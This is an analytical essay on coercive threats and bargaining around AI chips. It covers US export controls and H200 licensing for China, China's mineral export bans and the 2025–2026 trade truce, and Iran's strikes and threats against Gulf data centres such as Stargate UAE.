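A coercive threat gives the target a way out, but the US export controls of October 2022 gave China none, so they were a form of denial. Lawfare's *What's in the Commerce Department's Recent Export Controls* records that Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. No Chinese concession could satisfy that aim, because any relief from the controls would shrink the lead.

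Data-centre operators abroad can escape the November rule by cutting their Chinese business to below the threshold. BIS has warned that host countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or have their companies put on the Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers can sell them. BIS will also consider a country's own export controls and its help with enforcement when it reviews licences, according to National Law Review (2026), so Malaysia could gain easier access to chips by policing them better. But BIS has not named anything Beijing could do to end the restrictions on Chinese companies.

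Some threats look conditional but depend on something the target may already have done. Global Times reports that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said in November that Washington would tighten chip controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. The threat may discourage further smuggling, but if the chips are already there, China can't avoid the penalty by changing its behaviour now.

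American officials have also said that these controls are not negotiable. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in 2026, the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said the US had taken "off the table" all export controls "that are national security issues", according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). If Beijing believed this, it would have no reason to offer concessions in exchange for easing the controls. But Greer's wording left Washington free to decide which controls concern national security, and Beijing had already seen Washington change its mind about two chips.

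Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with American export rules. The Trump administration announced a ban on selling it to China in April 2025, then allowed the sales in July in return for 15% of the revenue. In December, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Trump said that approved Chinese customers could also buy the H200, with the government taking 25%. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimates that the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20.

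A month later, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal for such licences with case-by-case review. Under the new policy, Nvidia could send China no more than half as many H200s as it sold to customers in the United States, and Chinese buyers had to screen out unauthorised remote users. These conditions apply to companies and require nothing of the Chinese government, although the change followed trade talks with Beijing. If China made a concession in return for the H200, the rule does not mention it, so neither side could easily accuse the other of breaking the deal.

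Beijing then turned down most of what Washington had offered. It had already told Chinese companies not to buy the H20, on security grounds, and it withheld approval for large imports of the H200. By November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them in the previous quarter. Nvidia gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

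Chinese companies want the chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. But the Chinese government is holding back because it wants to rely less on American technology. Washington would have to bargain with that government, so it could get less in return for chips than the high prices suggest.

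The refusal may also have been a costly signal of resolve. By making its own companies go without American chips, Beijing gave some evidence that it could bear the loss. But the companies could still rent better chips in Malaysia, so refusing the H200 hurt them less than it appeared to. The November rule makes refusal more harmful. If Beijing now lets in the 600,000 chips from Hong Kong, that would show that its resolve depended partly on the rentals. The chips would also replace about half of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent for advanced work.

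### Why this leverage wears away

A threat to withhold something is most useful before anyone carries it out. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in May that leaving cloud rentals unregulated preserved leverage for later and let Washington see what Chinese technology companies were doing. Carrying out the threat uses up that leverage unless Washington is willing to lift the restrictions again. It also gives the target more reason to find other suppliers, and China has found several.

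One alternative is to make chips at home. TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei, expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80% of China's market for AI servers in 2026, The Korea Times reports. The foreign share would fall to 21%, from 34% the year before. These figures are a poor measure of how much China still needs Nvidia, because they cover only servers sold inside China, where Beijing itself limits what Nvidia can sell, and leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

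The Institute for Progress counts those as well and reaches a very different estimate. It expects China's computing power to grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026 to 8.8 million by the end of 2027, with about 65% of the total on American-designed chips, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on the forecast. Overseas rentals would grow from 1 million to 2.8 million, nearly a third of the total. The institute made this forecast while it was still urging Washington to restrict rentals, so the rental figures show roughly what the November rule could take away. If every rental stopped and nothing replaced it, China would still have about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, more than it has now.

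Chinese production is growing, though from a low base. According to *الصين تلجأ إلى استئجار رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للالتفاف على القيود الأمريكية*, a report by Syria's state news agency, SANA, the institute expects it to reach the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2026 and to add 1.3 million in 2027, when it expects the United States to add more than fifty times as much. So the leverage is declining slowly, and by some measures the gap is still widening.

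Chinese developers also need less computing power than their rivals to stay close behind. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage in computing power at about 16 to 1, yet the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. A government that can copy much of its rival's progress will concede less to get its rival's chips.

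### Does selling chips make China dependent?

Supporters of selling argue that it would preserve American leverage, because each H200 a Chinese company buys would deprive Huawei of revenue and keep Chinese engineers building their models around Nvidia's hardware and software. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, said in January that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

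Opponents reply that China would use the chips to catch up and then stop buying them. The Atlantic Council expects Chinese companies to link large numbers of H200s into clusters that rival newer chips, and to move away from Nvidia once domestic plants can meet their needs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* adds that China will depend on foreign chips whether or not Nvidia sells to it. It finds that Huawei would fall further behind Nvidia each year to 2027, even on very generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei can make. Feith estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and could be seventeen times as powerful by 2027.

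Even if the two camps agreed on all these numbers, they would still disagree about whether China would work less hard on its own chips if it could buy American ones. China's handling of the H200 suggests its effort wouldn't drop. Chinese officials were reportedly ready to approve fewer than 200,000 of the chips, mainly for training models, and wanted companies to run their models on Chinese processors. China would then get American chips for the work its own chips do worst, and Huawei would keep much of the rest of the market, which is close to the opposite of what supporters of selling hope for.

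Beijing kept up its effort to make its own chips when Washington relaxed American restrictions, which counts against the claim that the restrictions drive that effort. They may still speed it up. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told Global Times that a long halt in H200 shipments could hasten the move to domestic chips.

Where Beijing sets no cap, Chinese companies may still choose Nvidia. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that complies with the export rules, with a combined list price above $35 billion. Sales on that scale would make the companies more dependent on Nvidia, but they would also give Nvidia a strong reason to lobby against a cut-off, which could make an American threat to stop the sales less credible.

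### The fear of tracking and remote shutdown

A chip that its maker could track or switch off would remain a source of leverage after delivery. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 could be tracked or switched off remotely, after members of the US Congress proposed that exported chips should report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any kill switch or back door. The regulator later banned purchases of the H20, citing security concerns, though the Atlantic Council thinks the ban may also have been meant to protect Chinese chipmakers or to hold out for better chips.

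Beijing has reason to worry about a kill switch in American chips even if it never finds one. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) recommends that American chips in the Gulf report where they are and who is using them, and that contracts automatically reduce a customer's computing power after a violation. The proposal concerns friendly states, but China can see from it what some American strategists would like chips to do. Under the H200 licences, chips from Taiwan must also pass through the United States for testing before they can go to China, which gives Chinese officials another reason to wonder whether someone has altered them.

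A remote switch would create the same assurance dilemma, making American threats more believable but American promises less so. If Washington can turn the chips off at any time, selling them concedes much less, and China should offer less in return. For example, if a chip is worth 100 to its buyer over its working life, a 40% chance that Washington will disable it halfway through lowers that value to 80. A buyer that ran a power grid or an army on the chip might not accept the risk at any price. Nvidia cannot easily remove this fear, because it is very hard to prove that a complicated chip has no hidden function.

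### The United Arab Emirates' bargain

Washington has set clearer conditions in its dealings with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) than in its chip policy towards China. The UAE wanted American chips for its AI industry, and Washington wanted Emirati companies to cut their ties with Chinese technology. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and received a seat on its board. According to War on the Rocks, White House officials welcomed the partnership because it pushed G42 to end its ties with Huawei. The American licence for chips at a Microsoft-run site in the UAE also had conditions, including limits on which foreign staff could enter.

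The Emirati side knew what it had to give up, and American companies working inside the data centres could check whether it had done so. Staged deliveries also help each side trust the other, because Washington could stop the next shipment if G42 went back to Huawei, and G42 could reconsider Huawei if Washington stopped delivering. Holland & Knight report that under the November rule, advanced chips going to the UAE still need an American licence unless only preapproved organisations take part. On 30 November the Commerce Department announced an agreement to let Qatar buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of American chips, according to a notice carried by the trade publication I-Connect007.

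These bargains have limits. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticises the assumption that governments will readily trade sovereignty for American technology. Gulf customers have used Huawei's cloud centre in Riyadh as an alternative when American approvals were slow, and its existence helped them negotiate better terms. Huawei can offer them little while it struggles to supply China, but that will change if its output grows. The American-backed data centres that the UAE gained are also among those Iran has threatened, and Washington's licences do not reduce that risk.

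## Counter-threats and the truce between Washington and Beijing

China, unlike the Gulf states, can answer an American threat over chips by cutting off materials that American factories need. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates for 2025 cited in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. It is also the leading producer of germanium. Manufacturers use these materials in semiconductors, satellites and military equipment.

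### How China withholds minerals

Beijing controls these exports much as Washington controls chips, by requiring licences. The main measure is the Commerce Ministry's Announcement No. 46 of December 2024. One clause bans exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military applications) to American military users. Under a separate clause, the ministry generally refuses licences for sales of dual-use gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to anyone in the United States, as UA.News' *China extends suspension of export restrictions for the US until January 27* (2026) explains. Under the same clause, the ministry checks buyers of graphite more strictly.

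China has kept the military ban in force ever since, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), so it works as denial. The wider ban is more useful for coercion because Beijing can suspend it in return for concessions and threaten to bring it back.

In April 2025 China also began to require licences for seven rare earth elements, after President Trump announced tariffs on imports from around the world, as VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) recounts. A licence system lets officials adjust exports without announcing a change. American officials have repeatedly complained that Chinese rare earth magnets arrive more slowly and in smaller amounts than they expected, The Business Times reports. Slow approvals hurt American manufacturers whether or not Beijing intends them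 as pressure, but they make a poor signal because Washington can't tell deliberate pressure from ordinary bureaucratic delay.

Beijing can also refuse to buy American chips, as it did with the H20 and most H200s, but putting pressure on Washington this way harms China too, because Chinese companies lose computing power.

Beijing can also threaten companies that carry out American policy, so that those doing business in both countries risk punishment in one for obeying the other. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department issued guidance that using certain advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend processors, anywhere in the world could break American export rules. China's Commerce Ministry replied that anyone who helped implement the guidance might be breaking Chinese law, according to SHINE's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'*.

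### How the 2025 escalation ended in Busan

On 29 September 2025 Washington extended its export restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by firms on its blacklists. The restrictions had previously applied only to companies named on the lists, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates*. On 9 October China expanded its controls on rare earths and lithium battery materials. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October and agreed to lower tariffs and pause other trade measures for a year. Washington suspended its ownership rule and China suspended its October controls. China also suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to The Business Times' *China suspends ban on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony to US* (2025).

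The Straits Times writes that China's mineral export controls helped pressure Washington to back down, and GZERO Media, which covers geopolitics, calls the Chinese retaliation massive and effective. The retaliation succeeded as compellence, since Washington reversed a rule it had issued only a month earlier. But the success was limited, because China suspended its original minerals ban even though the American chip controls that had provoked it in 2024 stayed in place.

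The truce's published terms cover tariffs, purchases and particular export controls. The Business Times describes a broader, tacit bargain in which Washington refrains from all new technology restrictions in exchange for minerals. Because this bargain is unwritten, each government can decide for itself what counts as a new restriction.

Washington had already tested the limits of the truce in June 2026, when it issued guidance on chip sales to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) reports that lawyers regarded the guidance as a clarification because existing rules already restricted those subsidiaries' purchases of advanced chips. China's Commerce Ministry urged Washington to correct its "erroneous practices" but made no threats, as Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* shows.

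In November Washington again said it was only closing loopholes, but this time Beijing treated the rule as a breach. Washington also complained about the slow magnet shipments, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was buying the soybeans it had promised but falling short on other farm goods, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026).

### When the truce expires

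News reports give conflicting dates for the end of the truce, partly because its parts expire separately.

| Measure | First pause ran until | Pause now runs until |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff truce | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's rare-earth controls of October 2025 | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |
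| China's ban on dual-use exports to US military users | Never paused | In force |

The ministry's 2025 notice set the minerals suspension to end on 27 November 2026, and the extension added two months. Tom's Hardware mistakenly gave the end date as November 2027. Some reports date the renewal of the truce to September and others to November. Bessent announced it on 23 September, and the two governments formalised it on 9 November, when Beijing extended its pause on the rare-earth controls, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*.

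The minerals suspension now outlasts the tariff truce by 17 days. If Washington let tariffs rise on 10 January, Beijing would have until 27 January to decide how to respond. The original dates were also 17 days apart, so the gap is probably not a deliberate signal.

A short suspension still affects the bargaining, because Beijing can retaliate by letting it expire, without having to announce a new restriction. But the expiry date also tests Beijing's threats, because extending the suspension shows that it has decided not to retaliate yet.

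### The exchange of November 2026

On 16 November, BIS released its rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, though one copy of its press release is dated 15 November and another 16 November. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule took effect on 19 November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same day.

Washington attached no demand to the rule, so Chinese officials had to infer why it had been issued and what might follow. The timing suggested resolve, because Washington acted eleven days before the minerals suspension ran out, when Beijing could easily retaliate. A government that feared losing the minerals would have had good reason to wait. Bessent had spent months pushing for action that would signal resolve, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*, and got his way hours before he and Trump left for Asia.

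But Washington may not have timed the rule with Beijing in mind. Four days earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports of an affair with a Chinese businesswoman whom American officials suspect of spying. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, thinks the controversy drove the rule. If so, Beijing can learn more from the rule about domestic pressure on the administration than about the administration's plans for China.

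On 17 November, two Chinese ministries replied. The Foreign Ministry said China would take "necessary measures" and attached no condition. The Commerce Ministry said China would take countermeasures if Washington persisted, and asked for consultation. The Commerce Ministry also accused Washington of departing from a consensus between the two presidents, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*.

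"Persist" could have meant letting the rule take effect two days later, enforcing it strictly or adding more restrictions. The vague wording let Beijing decide afterwards whether Washington had persisted. The ministry also named no penalty, though it was well known that the minerals suspension would end on 27 November.

Washington could infer that Beijing was angrier than in June, when it had made no threat. It could infer much less from the phrase "necessary measures", which was cheap talk because officials used it whether or not they meant to act. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control measures* (2024) reported that the Commerce Ministry used the same words on 2 December 2024 in response to American chip controls. The ministry banned the minerals that month, but no ban followed in November 2026.

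On 18 November, Xi met Trump at the airport, something he had never done as president for another foreign leader, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Xi was returning a welcome that Trump had given him in September. At their meeting on 19 November, Xi said that the two countries should manage differences they couldn't yet resolve and prevent escalation. Trump's opening remarks and China's official account of the meeting did not mention chips. Neither leader publicly asked the other for concessions over the rule, even though it took effect that day.

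The greeting required little of Xi, but it would have been awkward to reimpose a minerals ban a week after embracing Trump on a red carpet. Washington could therefore infer that Beijing wanted to avoid a quick escalation. Beijing also received a signal that week, when Trump suggested in a Fox News interview that the United States might allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. That would be a large concession, but Trump's term will be ending or over by then.

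On 24 November, three days before the minerals suspension was due to end, the Commerce Ministry extended it by two months and made no new demand. Beijing gave up its easiest chance to retaliate, but only until January. In Global Times, Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under the ministry, called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility".

Washington could not be sure what had prompted the extension, because hours earlier Nvidia had brought back Huang, a leading opponent of chip controls. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told The Straits Times that Beijing had probably already planned the extension but might have announced it early to send Trump a message. The dates support his view that it was already planned. UA.News reports that the ministry dated its notice Monday 23 November, and Nvidia's announcement came late that evening in Beijing. The two-month term also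 matches what the governments agreed in September for the rest of the truce. Beijing was therefore probably keeping to that schedule despite the chip rule, rather than rewarding Huang's return.

Beijing's warning was compellence on 17 November, but within a week it had become deterrence. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University then told The Straits Times that Beijing kept "a re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next chip move went further. This position lets Washington keep the November rule as long as it adds no new ones. Washington could read this as patience, or as evidence that it can impose one restriction at a time without consequences.

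On 25 November the United States proposed tariffs of 20% on a large share of Chinese exports. It warned that the rate could reach 40% if negotiations failed, according to Fakti.bg's *New US Tariffs Threaten Truce with China* (2026). Washington told Beijing how to avoid the higher rate, which it had not done in the chip rule. China's Commerce Ministry replied that it reserved the right to take "necessary measures".

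On 30 November, China announced export controls on some advanced robots, starting on 29 December. Chinese companies made 97% of the humanoid robots shipped in the first nine months of 2026. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) calls the controls a tit-for-tat response to America's July restrictions on foreign robots, not to the chip rule. The Commerce Ministry gave a different reason, that the robots have military uses such as reconnaissance. It also said it had told other governments in advance, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026).

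No Chinese official has said that these controls were the countermeasures Beijing had threatened over chips. That silence protects the truce but weakens the controls as coercion, because Washington does not know what it would have to do to get them lifted.

### Mixed messages from Washington

A signal is hard to read when its senders disagree. In the week before the rule, Bessent publicly blamed the Commerce Department for a delay in blacklisting Megaspeed, the Singapore company that American authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had wanted the listing for months, but Bessent said "Commerce has the pen", in remarks that Perfil's *Mano dura con China, guante blanco con Xi* published in Spanish. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also argued for a softer rule on rented chips.

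The dispute was visible in the press release, in which BIS credited the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, although the rule was issued in the name of Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. According to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*, Christopher Padilla, a former under secretary of commerce, called it unprecedented for BIS to distance itself from the rule this way and thought the public dispute sent an ambiguous signal to businesses, allies and China.

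On the day the rule came out, Trump told reporters that one view was not to insult China and the other was to go "down and dirty", and that neither was right or wrong. He also said that day that selling China the less advanced chips was "a good thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access to AI*. Singapore and Malaysia were investigating Megaspeed's shipments, but Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back on the company to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, WOKV's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* reports.

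Huang's return added to the confusion. The businesswoman in the reports was a former Megaspeed executive. Beijing denies that she is an intelligence agent, and Megaspeed says it takes American export controls extremely seriously. Orton (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* that Trump said the US attorney general had confirmed there was no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang.

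On 17 November, Nvidia's board rejected Huang's offer to return, but it accepted six days later. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia caps a comeback bid that stumbled* that Trump told CNBC the board "decided to do what we wanted them to do". That remark made a company's choice of chief executive look like a statement of chip policy. Wilder thinks Beijing saw it as a huge victory, because it showed that Trump believes in selling technology to China whatever other officials want. The rule still stayed in force, and Trump asked Nvidia to continue its internal investigation into its compliance with export controls.

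A hypothetical example shows how much a divided government can weaken its own signal. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that Washington plans to keep tightening chip controls. Suppose also that Washington would issue a rule like November's 80% of the time if it had such plans, and 20% of the time if it did not. After seeing the rule, Beijing should raise its estimate to 80%. But if a scandal or a fight between departments could produce the same rule, Washington might issue it 60% of the time even without such plans. Beijing's estimate should then rise only to 57%.

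Divisions within the US government also weaken its promises. Trump can offer Xi restraint, but other officials may push through another rule, and Congress can pass a law. The Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections on 3 November, and Guo Shan of Hutong Research, an economic consultancy, told CNA that this left Trump less room to deliver on promises. Guo added that Chinese officials "don't really know who they can talk to".

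In November, however, the confusion may have helped preserve the truce. Zhou told The Straits Times that Beijing recognised that American agencies have "different practices" and was giving Washington time to decide what it wanted. By treating the rule as the work of particular agencies, Beijing could hold off retaliating without appearing to back down before Trump. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, similarly told NDTV that divisions in the administration were behind the curbs, which gave Beijing more reason to protect its relationship with the president. The Los Angeles Times describes Bessent as an "enforcer" who takes a harder line than Trump will. That could be a deliberate division of labour, but the months of delay and the public recriminations suggest a real dispute is more likely.

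This way of avoiding a clash depends on whether Trump can restrain the rest of the government. GZERO Media expects Congress to attach more export controls to the annual defence bill. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that a bill to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China would probably cross "a pretty big red line" for Beijing. If Congress passed such a bill, Beijing could not blame it on a quarrel between two departments.

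### Is the truce stable?

One view of the truce is that each side can hurt the other too much for either to risk a break. GZERO Media argues that a new cold war over AI is unlikely because the two economies depend on each other. The 2025 escalation fits this view, since both governments withdrew their newest measures within weeks. Some evidence also suggests that fear of China's reaction restrained Washington in 2026. By Trump's own account, that fear may have delayed action against Megaspeed, and the Los Angeles Times reports that concern for relations with Xi slowed the chip rule.

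But China's leverage at most delayed and softened the rule. Beijing may also have had reasons other than fear of American retaliation for its restraint afterwards. Xi faces a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027 and has reason to want calm abroad before then. Zhou also said that China's response would depend on how much the rule hurt Chinese companies, which nobody could know in November.

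The other view is that both governments are keeping the truce only until they need each other less. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told The Business Times that China's priority was to wean itself off the United States "within the next two to three years". In July Trump ordered the Pentagon to stop granting most exemptions from its ban on Chinese critical minerals, starting on 1 January 2027. The Straits Times reports that on 17 November, while Beijing was threatening countermeasures, Trump was in Manila promoting deals with India, Japan and Australia to reduce reliance on any single supplier of critical minerals.

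Each government also tries to keep the other country dependent on its suppliers. On 30 November several US agencies warned that Beijing was trying to stop American companies from diversifying their suppliers. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University sees the robot controls as part of a systematic effort by China to control technologies in which Chinese companies play a key role. Supporters of chip sales in Washington hope to keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia.

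The two views are compatible, because leverage can keep the peace while each side works to reduce its dependence on the other. They differ over what happens as one side succeeds. If mutual dependence holds the truce together, the truce should weaken once either government can do without the other's supplies. This commitment problem gives a government that expects its leverage to fade a reason to use it early.

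Neither country has ended its dependence on the other yet. The Pentagon has told contractors that it will still grant exemptions where necessary, according to the Russian news agency Interfax, citing Bloomberg. Contractors had warned that American and friendly suppliers alone could not provide enough material for the missiles, ammunition and engines that the conflict with Iran requires. China still relies on American-designed chips for most of its computing power.

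While this lasts, two-month extensions suit both governments, because each has to trust the other only briefly and can stop cooperating if the other breaks its word. But both have to decide again before they have learned much. The minerals suspension ends on 27 January, three weeks before the deadline for data centres abroad that already serve large Chinese customers to get American licences. Unless Washington starts deciding on those licences early, Beijing will have to choose whether to bring back the minerals ban before it knows how strictly Washington will enforce the chip rule.

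## Threats to strike or disable data centres and chip plants

Iran's drones can reach data centres in the Gulf that American AI companies own or use. Iran has no equivalent of China's threat to restrict gallium exports, because it sells nothing these companies depend on. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, Iran damaged several of these data centres and threatened many more. It did this to increase the harm its attackers would suffer from the war, not to slow anyone's AI development.

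### The March strikes

On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* from RUSI, a defence think tank in London. RUSI calls this the first physical attack on the public cloud, meaning data centres that rent out computing power to any customer.

Amazon divides each cloud region into zones, separate sites that can take over from one another after a fire or power cut. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes defeated this design by knocking out two of the UAE's three zones at once. Banks, payment services and ride-hailing apps in the Gulf had problems for more than a day, according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026).

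RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli armed forces used the buildings it struck, and concludes that the strikes were mostly a message to everyone who supports American military power. Iran attached no conditions to this message until later, so at first neither Amazon nor the UAE could tell how to avoid another strike.

### Four threats and their conditions

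| Date (2026) | Threat | Condition | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of March | Retaliation against 18 named companies after a deadline | None that the companies could meet | The companies and their staff |
| 3 April | "Annihilation" of energy and IT sites, with the Stargate UAE data centre shown on a map | If the US bombs Iranian power and desalination plants | Washington, the UAE and Stargate's partners |
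| 12 October | Strikes on US-linked data centres, AI sites and internet cables | If the US attacks Iran again | Washington and Gulf governments |
| 29 November | Strikes on data centres that US companies are building | If President Trump restarts the war | American investors and voters |

Channels linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards issued the first of these threats. They named 17 American companies and G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company, and advised employees to leave their workplaces by 8 pm Tehran time on 1 April. In The Express Tribune's *Big Tech targets in Iran war* (2026), Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment describes the aim as compellence. Iran wanted the United States and the Gulf states to end their operations, although the companies it threatened had no power to end the war.

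On the day of the deadline, the *Financial Times* reported another strike on Amazon's operations in Bahrain. Most of the other companies were unharmed. *Iran threatens to "annihilate" Stargate AI data center backed by OpenAI and Nvidia* (Thubron, 2026) mentions only Amazon sites and slight damage to the front of a building that Oracle used in Dubai. Iran had shown that it would hit an American technology company, but being on its list did little to predict which company would be hit.

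The April threat was more precise. In a video, Iranian military spokesman Ebrahim Zolfaghari threatened retaliation if Trump bombed Iran's power and desalination plants, as he had threatened to do, so Washington knew what to avoid. The threat was also proportionate, since Iran would be attacking infrastructure in response to attacks on its own. Iran had already struck data centres in the same country. A ceasefire began within a week, so it is impossible to tell whether the video restrained Washington.

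A fuller ceasefire agreement in June also broke down. On 21 July the Revolutionary Guards announced a new attack on Amazon in Bahrain, according to The New Arab's *Gulf data centres targeted by Iran* (2026). They justified it by citing Amazon's cloud services for American military intelligence, according to *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report in Egypt Independent. The attack made Iran's later threats more credible, but it weakened the assurance that must accompany them, that Iran will spare the sites if Washington holds back. If Amazon's long-standing contracts are reason enough for a strike, American restraint alone cannot protect the sites.

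The October warning came from a much more senior official, Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Guards who had become secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council in August. Press TV headlined his interview on Iranian state television *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (2026). The warning did not specify what would count as an attack, and the United States has continued to hit Iranian targets occasionally in what it calls limited or defensive strikes.

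Andreas Krieg of King's College London took Iran's warning seriously, but he distinguished Iran's ability to cause serious disruption from an ability to destroy the Gulf's digital infrastructure systematically (*Iran threatens Gulf data centres*, Dominican Republic Post, 2026, reprinted from Al Jazeera). He told Al Jazeera that the warning was meant to deter, and was addressed to Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha as much as to Washington, because it might lead the three Gulf governments to oppose a new round of American strikes.

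In November Rezaei told Americans directly, in a CNN interview carried in WSVN's *Iran’s top security official vows to inflict ‘economic crisis’*, that if Trump restarted the war, a crisis worse than that of 1929 would leave no American family's wealth untouched. This condition was also unclear. Rezaei called the American naval blockade of Iran an act of war already and said Iran was preparing to break it. If Iranian ships ran the blockade and American ships fired on them, each government could accuse the other of restarting the war.

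Earlier that month Trump had called a return to war "highly unlikely" as long as talks made progress. If war does not resume, Iran's threat will appear to have worked even if it made no difference.

The American public was not an ideal audience for the threat either, because a threat to destroy something works best on people who want to keep it. IBTimes UK's *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres* (2026) describes social media users jokingly suggesting data centres near their own homes as targets. The jokes are weak evidence of public opinion, but in the midterm elections voters had favoured restricting data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests.

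### Why reveal a hidden location?

The April video zoomed in on an apparently empty patch of Abu Dhabi on Google Maps, then switched to a night-vision picture of the Stargate site. The caption read "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google." The location, near Al Dhafra Air Base, was not public, but two people familiar with it confirmed that Iran had identified it correctly, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

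Unlike the talk of annihilation around it, the map was evidence, because Iran could not have pointed to the secret site without knowing where it was. Emirati officials and the companies building the site, who were among those Iran most wanted to convince, could check the map at once. The video also showed the chief executives of partner companies, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI, which made clear that Iran was addressing them too.

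By revealing the location, Iran gave the UAE a reason to strengthen its defences there. An attacker planning to strike soon might therefore have preferred to keep quiet, but one that wanted to deter could accept the loss of surprise because a half-built data centre can't be moved.

However, the map proved less than the video implied. The wider campus was to cover 26 square kilometres, and a building site of that size next to an air base is hard to hide from satellites. Knowing its location also does not show that Iran could get a drone past air defences or would accept the consequences of an attack.

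### How the UAE and the companies responded

Stargate UAE is the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus. G42 leads the project, which gets its American chips under the deal that required the UAE to cut its AI ties with China. Six people told Reuters in September that the UAE was quietly revising the plans. Four of them said the campus would now probably become a network of data centres across the country.

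The first phase, a 1-gigawatt site costing $30 billion, is expected to go ahead at its current location, with some added protection against air attack. For the rest, officials are considering underground buildings, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The redesign also includes equipment to intercept and jam drones and missiles. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect costs and completion dates.

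Spreading data centres across more sites would force Iran to hit more places to do the same damage. But training one large model across distant sites requires very fast links between them, and those links are targets too. Philip Wray of the insurer MSIG USA told CNN that data centres are essentially giant warehouses, and that little can be done to harden them against bombs and drones.

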